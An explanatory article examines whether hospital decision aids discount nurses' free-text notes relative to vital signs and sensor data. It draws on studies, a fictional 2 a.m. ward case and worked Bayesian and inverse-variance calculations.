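# Whether AI decision aids discount free-text human reports relative to sensor data

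## What human reports and sensor feeds are, and how decision aids use them

A decision aid is software that turns evidence into a score, forecast or recommendation for a person who then decides. Hospitals, intelligence services and makers of everyday devices use decision aids, which receive two broad kinds of evidence. A human report is an observation that someone gives in their own words, spoken or written, such as a nursing note, a patient's message or an informant's account. A structured feed is data that arrives in fixed fields or as regular numbers, such as vital signs, laboratory values or sensor logs. Many decision aids now learn from past data how to combine their inputs, and it is an open question whether they give human reports too little weight.

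In a fictional case, a patient on a general hospital ward has had a normal heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, breathing rate and oxygen level at every check since the afternoon. At 2 a.m. the nurse adds a short note saying that the patient is quieter than usual and left dinner untouched. The ward's decision aid has the numbers, and perhaps the note, and must estimate the risk that the patient will get seriously worse over the next day. The example leaves out what happens to the patient because that would be unknown at 2 a.m.

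Cases like it do happen. *Your clinical notes can save lives with AI* (Jacob, 2025) gives a physician's account of a 74-year-old man with pneumonia whose vital signs were all normal when a nurse wrote a very similar note, also at 2 a.m. By morning he had a fever, low blood pressure and confusion, and within hours he was in intensive care with septic shock. This anecdote doesn't show how often such a note precedes deterioration, because cases where the patient was quiet only because he was asleep are rarely written up.

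### What each source can record

A nurse's note that a patient is "quieter than usual" compares the patient with the same patient on other nights, which no bedside monitor measures. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025), in *When Nurses Worry*, trace nurses' worry to this familiarity with the patient, which gives them a baseline for noticing change. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed 18 studies of what worries nurses on general wards and condensed 170 descriptions into 37 signs. The descriptions include a quieter patient and a patient who is not eating. The worry sometimes came before any change in vital signs. In several of the studies, though, it rested partly on small changes in those signs, so a nurse's note and the monitor are not always independent evidence.

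Much of what clinicians write has no counterpart in the coded fields of a patient's record. Seinen, Kors and colleagues (2025), in *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity*, used software to extract medical concepts from the notes of 1.8 million patients of Dutch general practitioners, then looked for a similar concept among each patient's coded entries. Only 13% of the concepts in the notes had a coded match, while 42% of the coded concepts had a match in the notes. Visits for depression yielded nearly twelve written concepts for every coded event, while visits for diabetes yielded little more than one. These are only counts, and a concept without a code may be useless for prediction. The results would also differ in an intensive care unit, where machines take measurements all day.

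Human reports are hard to interpret partly because they arrive when somebody has time to write them. Rossetti, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Golden Rule for AI Model Inputs of Nurse-Generated Data*, give the example of a nurse who has just treated one patient when another needs resuscitation. The nurse will spend the next hour or so in the other room, leaving a gap in the first patient's record that has nothing to do with that patient's condition. They also warn against judging a comment by its length, since nurses often use a few words of free text to record what the form has no box for. But short comments can be vague. Jacob points out that "less talkative" may mean nothing at 2 a.m. in a patient who normally sleeps then, but a lot in one who normally wakes and chats.

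Reports are also sometimes wrong. Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in transcription*, filmed 135 surgical ward rounds and compared what people said at the bedside with what the junior doctor wrote down. Of the 1,230 points that mattered most for care, the notes left out 28.3% and contradicted 4.1%. One patient said she still felt nauseous, and the doctor recorded that she denied nausea. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact*, checked the copied passages in 173 notes by resident doctors in an intensive care unit and found at least one error in 86% of the notes. Most of the errors were omissions, but some were statements that were no longer true.

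Both of those studies concern doctors' notes. A nurse's fresh two-line remark is probably less likely to contain old copied text, though the nurse can still misjudge the patient. In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), nurses scored their worry on a five-point scale, and reviewers later confirmed 77% of the 492 deteriorations the nurses had suspected. The figure was 68% for nurses with less than a year of experience.

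Structured feeds are easier to handle. A monitor takes the same measurement in the same unit all night, however busy the ward is, and software can compare each reading with the one from an hour before. But a sensor may precisely measure the wrong thing. In 2023 UC Davis Health, a hospital system in California, gave patients on its bone marrow transplant unit a chest sensor that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. Nurses there heard that it could help detect bleeding strokes early, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*. One of them, Melissa Beebe, objected that all three signs change late in such a stroke. Early on, the patient is hard to wake, slurs words or has poor balance, and the sensor measured none of these. The hospital dropped the device after a pilot of about a year and said that its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

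A fixed field also doesn't guarantee that a machine took the measurement, since nurses type in many of the values. Rossetti and colleagues describe electronic forms with "hard stops", which require a value before the nurse can continue, even if the question makes no sense for that patient. They also note that the record may contain oxygen readings from before and after a nurse turned up the patient's oxygen supply, both within the same hour. A model given only the column of numbers has no way to distinguish them.

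### Three kinds of decision aid

The simplest decision aids add up points from fixed fields. The Modified Early Warning Score, or MEWS, uses five observations: systolic blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness. Each is converted into points using a table. For example, a heart rate between 111 and 129 beats per minute gives 2 points. A total of 3 or 4 indicates intermediate risk and anything above 4 high risk, according to *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026). In that study, a missing observation counted as zero, the same as a normal one. The patient in the fictional case scores zero or close to it, and the nurse's sentence cannot change the total because MEWS has no field for it.

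A fusion model makes one prediction from two or more modalities, which are kinds of input that each have their own format. Its developers train it rather than write a points table. In training, an algorithm goes through the records of many past patients whose outcomes are known and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions come closer to those outcomes. Parts of the model called encoders first turn text and vital signs into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that the rest of the model can use. A good text encoder gives phrases of similar meaning similar embeddings. Seinen and colleagues needed to match a code for "Fracture: hand/foot bone" with the phrase "Closed fracture of hand", so they used an encoder that turns each phrase into a list of 768 numbers and treated a small angle between two lists as a sign of similar meaning.

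On the ward, one encoder would process the night's vital signs and another the nurse's words, and training would have determined how much each can change the final risk estimate. Researchers usually evaluate such models by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who got worse than to a randomly chosen one who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

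*Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) describes a fusion model that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will die, go on a ventilator or need drugs to maintain their blood pressure within 24 hours. Adding clinical notes to the structured data raised the AUROC by 2.5 percentage points, although the notes alone reached 0.527, where 0.5 is chance. Text that predicts almost nothing by itself can evidently still improve predictions from structured data, but a gain of this size doesn't show whether the model used all the information in the notes.

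Nurses' concern can improve a model's predictions even when the model uses none of their written notes. Wan and colleagues combined the observations in the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) with counts of how often nurses had charted each type of observation, on the theory that a worried nurse checks more often. The AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.71. The gain came from human judgment, but it reached the model through the structured feed.

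The third kind of decision aid is a general language model, which is trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word and then trained further to follow instructions. A clinician or a piece of hospital software puts the vital signs and the note into the prompt, the text to which the model responds, and asks for an assessment. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR, which Scientific American describes, lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record in roughly this way. The model receives both the temperature and the nurse's remark as text. How much weight it gives each depends on its general training and the wording of the prompt, so the weights may change when someone rephrases the question, and no table lists them. The fact that a points score ignores notes therefore doesn't show how a language model will treat them.

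### MIMIC, the records behind many of the studies

Researchers who want notes and numerical data from the same real patients often use MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care. It holds de-identified records from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers can access it after they complete a training course and sign a data use agreement.

The editions of MIMIC differ in the text they contain. The older one, described in *MIMIC-III Clinical Database* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016), covers more than 40,000 intensive-care patients from 2001 to 2012, with roughly hourly vital signs and notes by the staff who cared for them. Its table of notes has 2,083,180 rows, including nursing notes, according to documentation from MIT. The newer MIMIC-IV runs from 2008 to 2022 and includes 94,458 intensive-care stays. In *MIMIC-IV*, Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues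 (2024) say they deliberately left the data uncleaned and warn that implausible values may remain. The free text for this edition is in a separate collection, and *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) lists only two types of document in it: 331,794 discharge summaries and about 2.3 million radiology reports.

A remark like the one in the ward case could therefore appear in a study of MIMIC-III, but not in one that relies on the notes released with MIMIC-IV. A discharge summary covers the whole stay, so the clinician writing it already knows much of what a model would be trying to predict. If a MIMIC-IV study attributes better predictions to "clinical notes", the improvement may come from a radiologist's reading of a scan. In both datasets, the patients come from a single hospital, and most of the measurements come from units that monitor patients far more closely than a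 general ward does at night.

### Three meanings of "discount"

People who complain that software discounts human reports may mean different failures. In the simplest, the report never enters the software. MEWS leaves out the 2 a.m. note because it has no field for it. People reading the record can miss information for a similar reason. In *Registered Nurses’ Perspectives on Documenting Social Determinants of Health*, a nurse in Saudi Arabia explained that facts about a patient's social situation that have no field of their own go into the nursing notes, where staff cannot search for them, and are "kind of lost".

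A model may also receive the report but misread it. *A comparative analysis of large language models versus traditional information extraction methods* lists examples from the notes of COVID patients. Language models looking for fever missed sentences ending in "had been sick", and they marked diarrhea as absent where the writer had added that it "resolved". Missing a symptom seems to be a more common mistake than inventing one. *Development of a benchmarking dataset for symptom detection using large language models* tested nine models on transcribed consultations, and for the three most frequent symptoms, misses outnumbered false detections with one exception. However, the prompts were very basic, and the best model at spotting symptoms in short excerpts was GPT-4.1, which newer models have long since overtaken. Liu, Bouvier and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-III-Ext-Notes*, have since published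 150 nursing notes in which clinicians labeled 2,288 medical concepts, so that developers can measure misreading separately from how a model then uses the note.

In the remaining case, the model reads the report correctly but gives it too little weight. If asked about the ward patient, it would answer that the patient is withdrawn and has stopped eating, yet the note would hardly change its risk estimate. Only this failure is a fault of weighing, and neither a new input field nor better reading of medical prose would fix it. An engineer who deletes the note and gets the same risk estimate cannot tell which of the three failures has occurred.

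The aid may also be working correctly. If this patient is always quiet at 2 a.m. and has disliked every hospital dinner so far, the note should hardly change the estimate. Giving more weight to the numbers may also have been justified in the intensive-care model, whose predictions from notes alone were little better than a coin toss. A low weight is an error only if the report is more informative than the weight implies. Showing that requires knowing how often nurses write such a note about patients who later get worse, and how often they write it about patients who don't.

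## How much weight a report deserves

Suppose nurses on the fictional ward write a note of concern about 60% of the patients who get seriously worse over the next day, and about 10% of the patients who don't. A note like the one at 2 a.m. is then six times as common among patients who are about to deteriorate. Statisticians call this figure a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 does neither.

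Bayes' rule shows how to get from likelihood ratios to a risk. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A risk of 5% corresponds to odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

odds after the evidence = odds before × ratio for the vital signs × ratio for the note

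This calculation is valid only if the vital signs and the note are conditionally independent, meaning that among patients who will get worse, nurses are just as likely to write a note when the vital signs are normal as when they are abnormal, and the same holds among patients who won't. This assumption is doubtful because nurses look at monitors, but it makes the calculation easier to follow.

### The ward case in numbers

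Say that 5% of patients on the ward get seriously worse on an average night. Vital signs are normal in 40% of those patients and in 80% of the others, which gives normal signs a likelihood ratio of 0.5. They halve the odds from 1:19 to 1:38, a risk of 2.6%. The nurse's note then multiplies the odds by 6, which raises the risk to 13.6%.

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients, 50 will get worse and 950 won't. Vital signs are normal in 20 of the 50 and in 760 of the 950. Nurses write a note of concern about 12 of those 20 patients and 76 of those 760. So 88 patients have normal signs and a note of concern, and 12 of them, or 13.6%, get worse. Most of these notes are false alarms, but a patient with one is about five times as likely to get worse as the vital signs alone suggest.

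Discounts are easier to describe with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of 6 is 1.79. This is the note's evidence strength, or how far an aid's log-odds move when it sees the note alone. The note may move them less when the aid also sees the vital signs. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) fits such discounts to models that receive text and images, multiplying each source's evidence strength by an integration weight. The weight is 1 when there is no discount and 0 when the source has no effect.

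If the ward's aid gives the note an integration weight of 0.3, the log-odds rise by 0.54 instead of 1.79. The note multiplies the odds by only 1.7, and the estimated risk is 4.3% instead of 13.6%, so an alarm set at 10% does not go off. Given the note without the vital signs, the same aid would put the risk at 24%, so a developer who tested it on notes alone would find nothing wrong.

How much a discount matters depends on how close the patient is to the alarm threshold. Here the alarm sounds only if the integration weight is at least 0.8, so even a mild discount prevents it from sounding. For a patient whose vital signs are already terrible, the same discount might not change what anyone does.

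Real notes of concern may have likelihood ratios much higher than 6. On the four hospital units that Romero-Brufau and colleagues studied, a worry score of 3 or 4 on a scale from 0 to 4 had a likelihood ratio of 17.8 for transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. A score of 4 had a ratio of 40.4, with a margin of error from 27 to 60. But such transfers occurred on only 0.15% of patient-days, so even a score of 4 raised the risk only to 5.8%. A low risk estimate after a worried note therefore does not prove that an aid discounted the note, because the patient's risk may have been very low before it.

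These ratios are probably too high for free-text notes. The nurses picked a number on a form, and the study describes the hospital's nurses as "carefully selected and highly trained". They also phoned a doctor or other provider nearly every time they raised a score to 3 or 4, and some of those calls may have led to the transfers that the scores appeared to predict.

### What a misread note is worth

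A decision aid receives only what its software extracts from the nurse's note. Suppose the software catches 70% of notes that express concern and wrongly flags 10% of the remaining patients' records. Among patients who get worse, it correctly flags 42% (70% of the 60% with a concerned note) and wrongly flags 4% (10% of the other 40%), for a total of 46%. Among patients who don't, it correctly flags 7% (70% of the 10% with a concerned note) and wrongly flags 9% (10% of the other 90%), for a total of 16%. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 46 divided by 16, or about 2.9.

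With a ratio of 2.9, the ward patient's risk is 7.0%, and the 10% alarm stays silent again. Someone who knew only that concerned notes have a ratio of 6 would calculate an integration weight of about 0.6 and might call it bias, but this time the aid has weighed the flag correctly, because 2.9 is the right ratio for a flag from this extractor. The discount is correct for the model's input, even though it underweights what the nurse knew. Raising the weight would make the aid overreact to false flags, so the fix is to make the extractor read notes more accurately.

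False flags cause nearly all of the drop in the ratio. If the extractor still missed 30% of the concerned notes but produced no false flags, a flag's ratio would remain 6, since both 60% and 10% shrink by the same proportion. If it caught every concerned note but kept its 10% false-flag rate, the ratio would fall to 3.4. Misses, which were the more common mistake in the symptom-detection tests described earlier, don't reduce the weight of the notes that are flagged, though this doesn't help the patients whose notes the software missed.

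### Two estimates of one quantity

Many human reports concern an amount: how much a patient drank, how long the pain has lasted, what someone weighs. The standard here is inverse-variance weighting. A source's variance measures how widely its errors scatter, and the best weight for each source is proportional to 1 divided by its variance:

weight of source A = (1/variance of A) / (1/variance of A + 1/variance of B)

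Suppose a patient reports her weight as 70 kg, and such reports are typically off by 4 kg. A bed scale that is typically off by 2 kg shows 74 kg. The variances are 16 and 4, so weighting each source by the inverse of its variance gives the report a weight of 0.2 and the scale 0.8. The combined estimate is 73.2 kg, with a typical error of about 1.8 kg. Including the less accurate report therefore makes the estimate slightly better than the scale alone.

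People seem to do something like this without being aware of it. Ernst and Banks (2002) asked volunteers to judge the height of a ridge, about 55 mm high, by sight, by touch or by both. They first measured the smallest height difference people could reliably detect with each sense. It was about 8.5% of the height by touch, while by sight it rose from 4% with a clear picture to 20% as the experimenters added visual noise. From these figures, the formula predicts a weight for sight of about 0.8 with the clear picture and 0.15 with the noisiest one. The experimenters then made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm. As the noise increased, the volunteers' judgments shifted from the seen height toward the felt height, much as predicted. The noise changed at random between trials, so people must have reset the weights within the one second that each ridge was there.

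How much weight a source deserves depends on the circumstances. A bed scale's reading should count for less when the patient's leg is resting on the rail, as should the patient's own report if she last weighed herself three years ago. A decision aid with fixed weights can be right on average but wrong in both of these cases.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, follow a bell curve and average out to zero, and human reports often violate these assumptions. If patients as a group understate their weight by 3 kg, the aid should add 3 kg to the reported weight before combining it with the scale reading. Large conflicts between the two sources are a separate problem. If the scale shows 140 kg and the patient says 70 kg, the formula gives 126 kg, which is almost certainly wrong because one of the sources has failed altogether. Ernst and Banks kept the difference between sight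 and touch within 11%, and they suggest that people may disregard one of the senses when the conflict is larger.

*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) uses inverse-variance weighting as a benchmark for nine language models that estimate lengths and distances from text, images or both. GPT-5 Mini, a small model from 2025, had perfect accuracy with text alone but used the image inefficiently when given both, so accuracy with one source evidently doesn't guarantee skill at combining two. The simpler version of the benchmark takes each variance from the scatter of the model's own answers, so it would give full weight to an answer that is the same every time, even if it is wrong. The other version calibrates the answers first.

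### When the nurse has read the monitor

The 13.6% for the ward patient relied on the note and the vital signs being conditionally independent. Suppose instead that nurses worry partly because of what they see on the monitor. Among patients who get worse, they write a note about 80% of those with abnormal vital signs and 30% of those with normal ones. Among patients who don't get worse, the figures are 20% and 7.5%. Nurses still write notes about 60% of all patients who get worse and 10% of those who don't, so the note's likelihood ratio, measured across all patients, would still be 6.

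For a patient with normal signs, however, the ratio is 30 divided by 7.5, which is 4. The risk is then 9.5%, so an alarm set at 10% correctly stays silent. The ratio is also 4 for patients with abnormal signs. An aid that used a ratio of 6 would put their risk at 49% instead of 39%, because part of the nurse's concern repeats information the aid already has from the monitor. A nurse who has read the monitor thus adds less than one who came to the same conclusion without it. If a nurse only copies down the monitor's readings, the note deserves no weight once the aid has those readings.

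Developers of medical software have dealt with dependent observations for decades. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* compares two versions of a program that helped pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes. One version treated all observations as conditionally independent, which the developers knew to be false, and the other represented the dependencies between them. The evaluation found that representing the dependencies was worth the extra work. Human reports can also depend on one another. If three notes contain the same sentence because two doctors copied it from the first, the aid should count it as one observation.

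Dependence can also make a note stronger evidence. The nurse at 2 a.m. has presumably seen that the vital signs are normal and written the note anyway. According to Byrne and colleagues, hospitals often include nurses' worry among the criteria for calling for help so that nurses can act when the other markers show no deterioration. If nurses mostly write notes when they suspect a problem the monitor doesn't show, the ratio could be higher among patients with normal signs than across the whole ward.

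Which way it goes has to be measured, and much of the existing research is poorly suited to measuring it. The studies of worry that Douw and colleagues reviewed were all retrospective. Researchers who start from patients who deteriorated and look back for signs of worry can estimate the 60%, but they also need data on the nights when a nurse worried and nothing happened to estimate the 10%.

### When nobody writes anything

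If a note of concern raises the estimated risk, its absence must lower it. Nurses write no such note for 40% of the patients who get worse and 90% of those who don't, so the absence of a note has a likelihood ratio of 0.44. For a patient with normal vital signs, it lowers the estimated risk from 2.6% to 1.2%. An aid that ignores notes therefore underestimates the risk for patients with a note of concern and overestimates it for everyone else.

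But silence is only informative if the nurse had a chance to write. Suppose nurses are too busy to write anything on half of all nights, whatever the patient's condition. They then write notes about 30% of the patients who get worse and 5% of the others. A note still has a ratio of 6, but the ratio for silence moves from 0.44 to 0.74, much closer to 1, where it would provide no evidence either way. Silence while the nurse is at a resuscitation in another room also provides no evidence about the nurse's other patients. But if a nurse has stopped writing because the patient in front of them is collapsing, silence is a sign that the patient is getting worse.

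An aid can't distinguish between these silences when all it has is an empty text field. The worry form that Romero-Brufau and colleagues used avoids this problem by asking nurses for a score every shift. Nurses returned 93% of the forms, and about three-quarters of the scores at the start of a shift were zero. A zero means that a nurse considered the question and wasn't worried, which can't be inferred from a missing form.

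### The case for discounting human judgment

Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how far to trust human judgment in prediction, and their findings are the best reason to think that a decision aid should discount it. The argument began with Paul Meehl's book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared predictions about people made by a skilled professional weighing the information (clinical prediction) with those made by a formula or table (statistical prediction). Pederson (1974), in *A Test of Sawyer's Model for the Comparison of Predictive Methods*, recounts that Meehl found between sixteen and twenty comparisons, and that the formula did as well or better in all but one. Meehl added that he knew little about how skilled the clinicians were, and that in many of the studies the formula hadn't been tested on new cases.

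Later reviews of far more studies reached the same conclusion. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, count 136 studies and conclude that the formula is almost always equal or superior to informal judgment. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, but substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Practice has hardly changed. In a 2026 survey, *Clinicians’ practices and attitudes toward depression assessment*, about 10% of clinicians reported combining the information statistically, while 80% reported relying on their experience and judgment.

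Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection*, explain why people predict less accurately than mechanical rules. People weigh the same information differently from one case to the next, and they build coherent stories out of evidence that predicts little, such as the impression someone made in an unstructured interview. Weak information can then dilute strong information and make the prediction worse. Some nursing notes raise the same problem because they contain conclusions. A nurse who writes "I think he's becoming septic" has already combined several observations in their head during a busy night. Discounting that note is easier to defend than discounting "left dinner untouched", which records a single observation.

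None of this shows that what people observe is worth little. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer pointed out that Meehl's comparison concerned only how someone combines the data, and that how someone collects the data is a separate matter. A person can collect it by interviewing or observing, or an instrument such as a test can collect it by fixed rules. Pederson reproduces the six methods that result:

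| Who or what collects the data | A person combines it | A formula combines it |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Pure clinical | Trait ratings |
| An instrument | Profile interpretation | Pure statistical |
| Both | Clinical composite | Mechanical composite |

An early warning score that uses only monitor readings is purely statistical. A fusion model that also uses the nurse's note is a mechanical composite, because people supply observations and a formula sets the weight of those observations. When a doctor looks at the monitor, reads the note and decides for themselves, the method is a clinical composite.

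Sawyer reviewed 45 studies and found that combining data by formula was always at least as good as combining it by judgment, whether people or instruments had collected the data. When people combined the data by judgment, they predicted less well with both kinds of data than with the instruments' data alone. This second finding only covers cases where a person weighed the data, so it doesn't show that a formula should leave out human observations. Pederson notes that human observers may still have contributed something that the instruments didn't record.

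The psychologist Robert Holt objected that some of the formulas in Sawyer's survey hadn't been tested on new cases, that some of the "clinicians" hardly qualified as clinicians, and that the survey covered only quantitative data. He also argued that judgment enters at every stage, including the choice of what to measure. The objection about quantitative data matters most for free text, because Sawyer's formulas used human observations that somebody had already turned into numbers. A nurse's sentence would first have to be converted.

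Formulas that use human observations have sometimes predicted well. Pederson describes a study by Wollowick and McNamara of how much managers' responsibilities later grew. Written tests, exercises and personal characteristics each had a correlation of about 0.4 with that growth, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula that combined all three reached 0.62, compared with 0.37 when people combined them. The researchers hadn't tested the formula on a new group, so 0.62 is probably too high. Pederson also compared four of Sawyer's methods on two groups of 54 people at a Canadian government assessment center and found no significant differences, but few of the methods predicted performance at all, so there was little to compare.

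Adding human judgment to a formula doesn't always help. Meijer and colleagues discuss a method in which the decision maker gives each job candidate an overall rating, which the formula treats as one more score. In general this makes the decisions no better, and it can make them worse if the rating gets a high weight. Much of the reason is probably that the rater has usually seen the other scores and is largely repeating them. By contrast, a nurse who notices that a patient has gone quiet is reporting something that no other input contains.

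Such observations could fill gaps in medical records. *Improving event prediction using general practitioner clinical judgement*, a pilot study, notes that digital risk tools rarely capture how severe a disease is. It also calls the evidence inconclusive on whether data-driven tools outperform clinical judgment alone. This conclusion is more cautious than those of the large reviews, whose comparisons came from many fields and often had little to do with a doctor's practice records.

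The Apgar score for newborn babies, which Meijer and colleagues give as an example of a successful rule, shows how human impressions and a formula can work together. An observer gives the baby 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and skin color, and the score is the sum. Several of the inputs are human impressions, but the rule fixes in advance how much each one counts. This works because everyone scores the same five things. A nurse writing a free-text note chooses what to mention, and a formula can give "quieter than usual" its proper weight only if there are records of what happened to other patients after similar remarks. In *Man vs Model of Man*, Goldberg likewise requires that somebody be able to find out how the cues relate to the outcomes before a formula replaces a professional's judgment.

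## Decision aids that leave free text out

A score that takes only vital signs gives the 2 a.m. note on the fictional ward an integration weight of zero. The patient's estimated risk stays at 2.6% whether the nurse writes "quieter than usual" or "sitting up and joking". The score's list of inputs shows this discount, so no experiment is needed to find it. The harm it does is harder to determine, and depends on what the text would add to the numbers and how much of the nurse's judgment reaches the score in other ways.

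### Text-free scores in current use

Wan and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that simple scores like MEWS remain prevalent in hospitals. More complex scores usually leave out text as well. *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration in Ward* (2025) notes that machine-learning warning scores often take only structured data, such as vital signs and laboratory results. Its researchers knew of no earlier deep-learning model that combined notes with structured data to predict deterioration on general wards. The records company Epic supplied the best-known sepsis score in the United States to hundreds of hospitals. When Wong and colleagues tested it in 2021, it also worked from vital signs, laboratory values, medication orders and similar fields. These sources don't count hospitals, so the exact share of scores without text is uncertain.

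A score that leaves out free text can still be useful. The 2025 comparison cites studies in which hospitals that used machine-learning scores for deterioration had lower mortality. But these scores also raise many false alarms, which the comparison's researchers hoped to reduce by adding notes.

### Why builders leave notes out

Notes take more work to process than sensor data. A heart rate is ready for a model as soon as it is in the record. To use notes, the 2025 comparison first ran software that finds medical terms and replaces each with a code, so that "headache" becomes C0018681. This produced 31,418 different codes, and graphics-processor memory limited the input to the 360 most recent codes for each patient. A hospital using such a model would have to run the same extraction continuously, and its computer systems may limit what it can run. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered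 by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021) explains that CONCERN, a warning system based on nurses' record-keeping, uses logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, partly because one hospital group's existing systems could run it most easily. Clinicians had also asked for a model whose results they could understand.

Privacy is another reason to leave out free text. A hospital can find the names in a table of vital signs by column, but in a note a name can appear anywhere, such as in a remark about a daughter who phoned. Numeric data can also be restricted. The agreements behind the 2025 comparison prohibit its researchers from sharing any of the data.

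Notes may also arrive too late. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher, says that staff may take longer to enter vital signs as a shift gets busier, and that sicker patients make shifts busier. The same presumably applies to notes, whereas readings sent straight from a monitor avoid this delay. A developer who trains a model on finished records must therefore check when each entry reached the computer, or the model will learn from text that nobody had written at the time of the prediction.

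Hospitals also differ in what they ask nurses to write. Some have nurses chart only abnormal findings, while others require them to confirm that each finding is normal, according to Rossetti and colleagues. A record with no remark about a patient's breathing may therefore mean normal breathing in the first kind of hospital and a skipped question in the second. The amount of data also varies. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) reports about 5,600 data points per patient in one health system's database and about 1,000 in the other's, and attributes the difference to the systems' different records software.

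All of this makes a model that uses text harder to validate, which usually means testing it at a hospital whose data wasn't used to train it. In the 2025 comparison, researchers trained the models in Chicago, tested them in Wisconsin, and dropped every code that occurred only in the Wisconsin notes. A model that passes such a test may need retesting when a hospital changes its forms or nurses change their charting habits. CONCERN's developers planned to release a new version every three months, because nurses might chart differently once a score depended on their charting. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) reports that an interim check found no need for this, so the trial used one version throughout.

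Language models have weakened the argument that free text takes too much work to process, since they can read a note without a custom dictionary of codes. They don't shorten the delay before a busy nurse writes the note.

### What notes add to a score

Nursing notes contain information about how patients will fare. Huang, Gray and colleagues (2021) trained models on notes from the first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether a patient would die in the hospital or stay in the unit for a week or more (*Using nursing notes to improve clinical outcome prediction in intensive care patients*). The best model reached an AUROC of 0.826 with nursing notes alone, compared with 0.796 for physicians' notes and 0.839 for both. But these models did not use vital signs or laboratory values. A note that says "blood pressure dropping, started second drug" could predict death well and still add nothing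 to a model that already has the blood pressure and the drug.

An older and larger study, *Validation of Prediction Models for Critical Care Outcomes Using Natural Language Processing* (2018), comes closer to answering the question. It reported an AUROC of 0.922 for predicting deaths among 101,196 intensive-care patients. Its model used clinical text, but it also used every available vital sign and laboratory value, while the older approaches it improved on used only each patient's most abnormal values. Some of the improvement must therefore come from the additional measurements.

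The 2025 comparison included one model trained on 55 structured variables and five trained on the same variables plus codes from clinical notes, which each of the five represented differently. The training data came from 284,302 patients on wards at the University of Chicago, and the test data from 248,055 patients at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Each model predicted whether a patient would die or move directly to intensive care within 24 hours. Across both groups, 26,281 patients (4.9%) had one of these outcomes during their stay.

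Because deterioration is rare, the researchers relied mainly on AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. It summarizes the share of a model's alarms that are correct as the model detects more of the cases, and higher is better.

| Inputs | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data only | 0.870 | 0.199 |
| With codes grouped by similar meaning | 0.870 | 0.199 |
| With codes as embeddings from a medical text encoder | 0.859 | 0.208 |
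| With codes grouped by diagnosis category, marked present or absent | 0.866 | 0.194 |
| With codes grouped by diagnosis category, as learned embeddings | 0.867 | 0.166 |
| With every code separate, as learned embeddings | 0.860 | 0.158 |

At best, the notes made almost no difference, and otherwise they made predictions worse. The model with the highest AUPRC had the lowest AUROC, so even its small gain depends on the choice of measure. The researchers conclude that the codes did not meaningfully improve performance. They can't explain why, but they suggest the codes may repeat what the structured data already contain or add more noise than information.

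This is strong evidence against adding a list of medical terms to a good structured model, but much weaker evidence about a nurse's note such as "quieter than usual". Extraction software may find nothing to code in that phrase, and a code for drowsiness would lose the comparison with other nights. The terms that most influenced one of the models included "chemotherapy", "dialysis procedure" and "nothing by mouth", which hospitals usually also record as orders or procedures. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't use the raw text and can't draw strong conclusions about the value of notes in general. Even the model without notes used some of the nurses' documentation, in the form of structured variables.

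Notes improve performance by a few points elsewhere, as in the intensive-care model described earlier. A null result can also occur when a fusion model receives useful text but fails to use it.

### Counting entries instead of reading them

Wan and colleagues used the records of 63,285 intensive-care admissions at 208 US hospitals to compare MEWS with a model that used only the number of nurses' entries and a model that combined both. In 3,420 of the admissions, the patient died or had a cardiac arrest. The models used data from between 36 and 12 hours before the death, arrest or discharge. MEWS was right in 12% of its alarms, the entry-count model in 19% and the combined model in 26%. The combined model also caught slightly more of the patients who got worse, 28% compared with 24% for MEWS.

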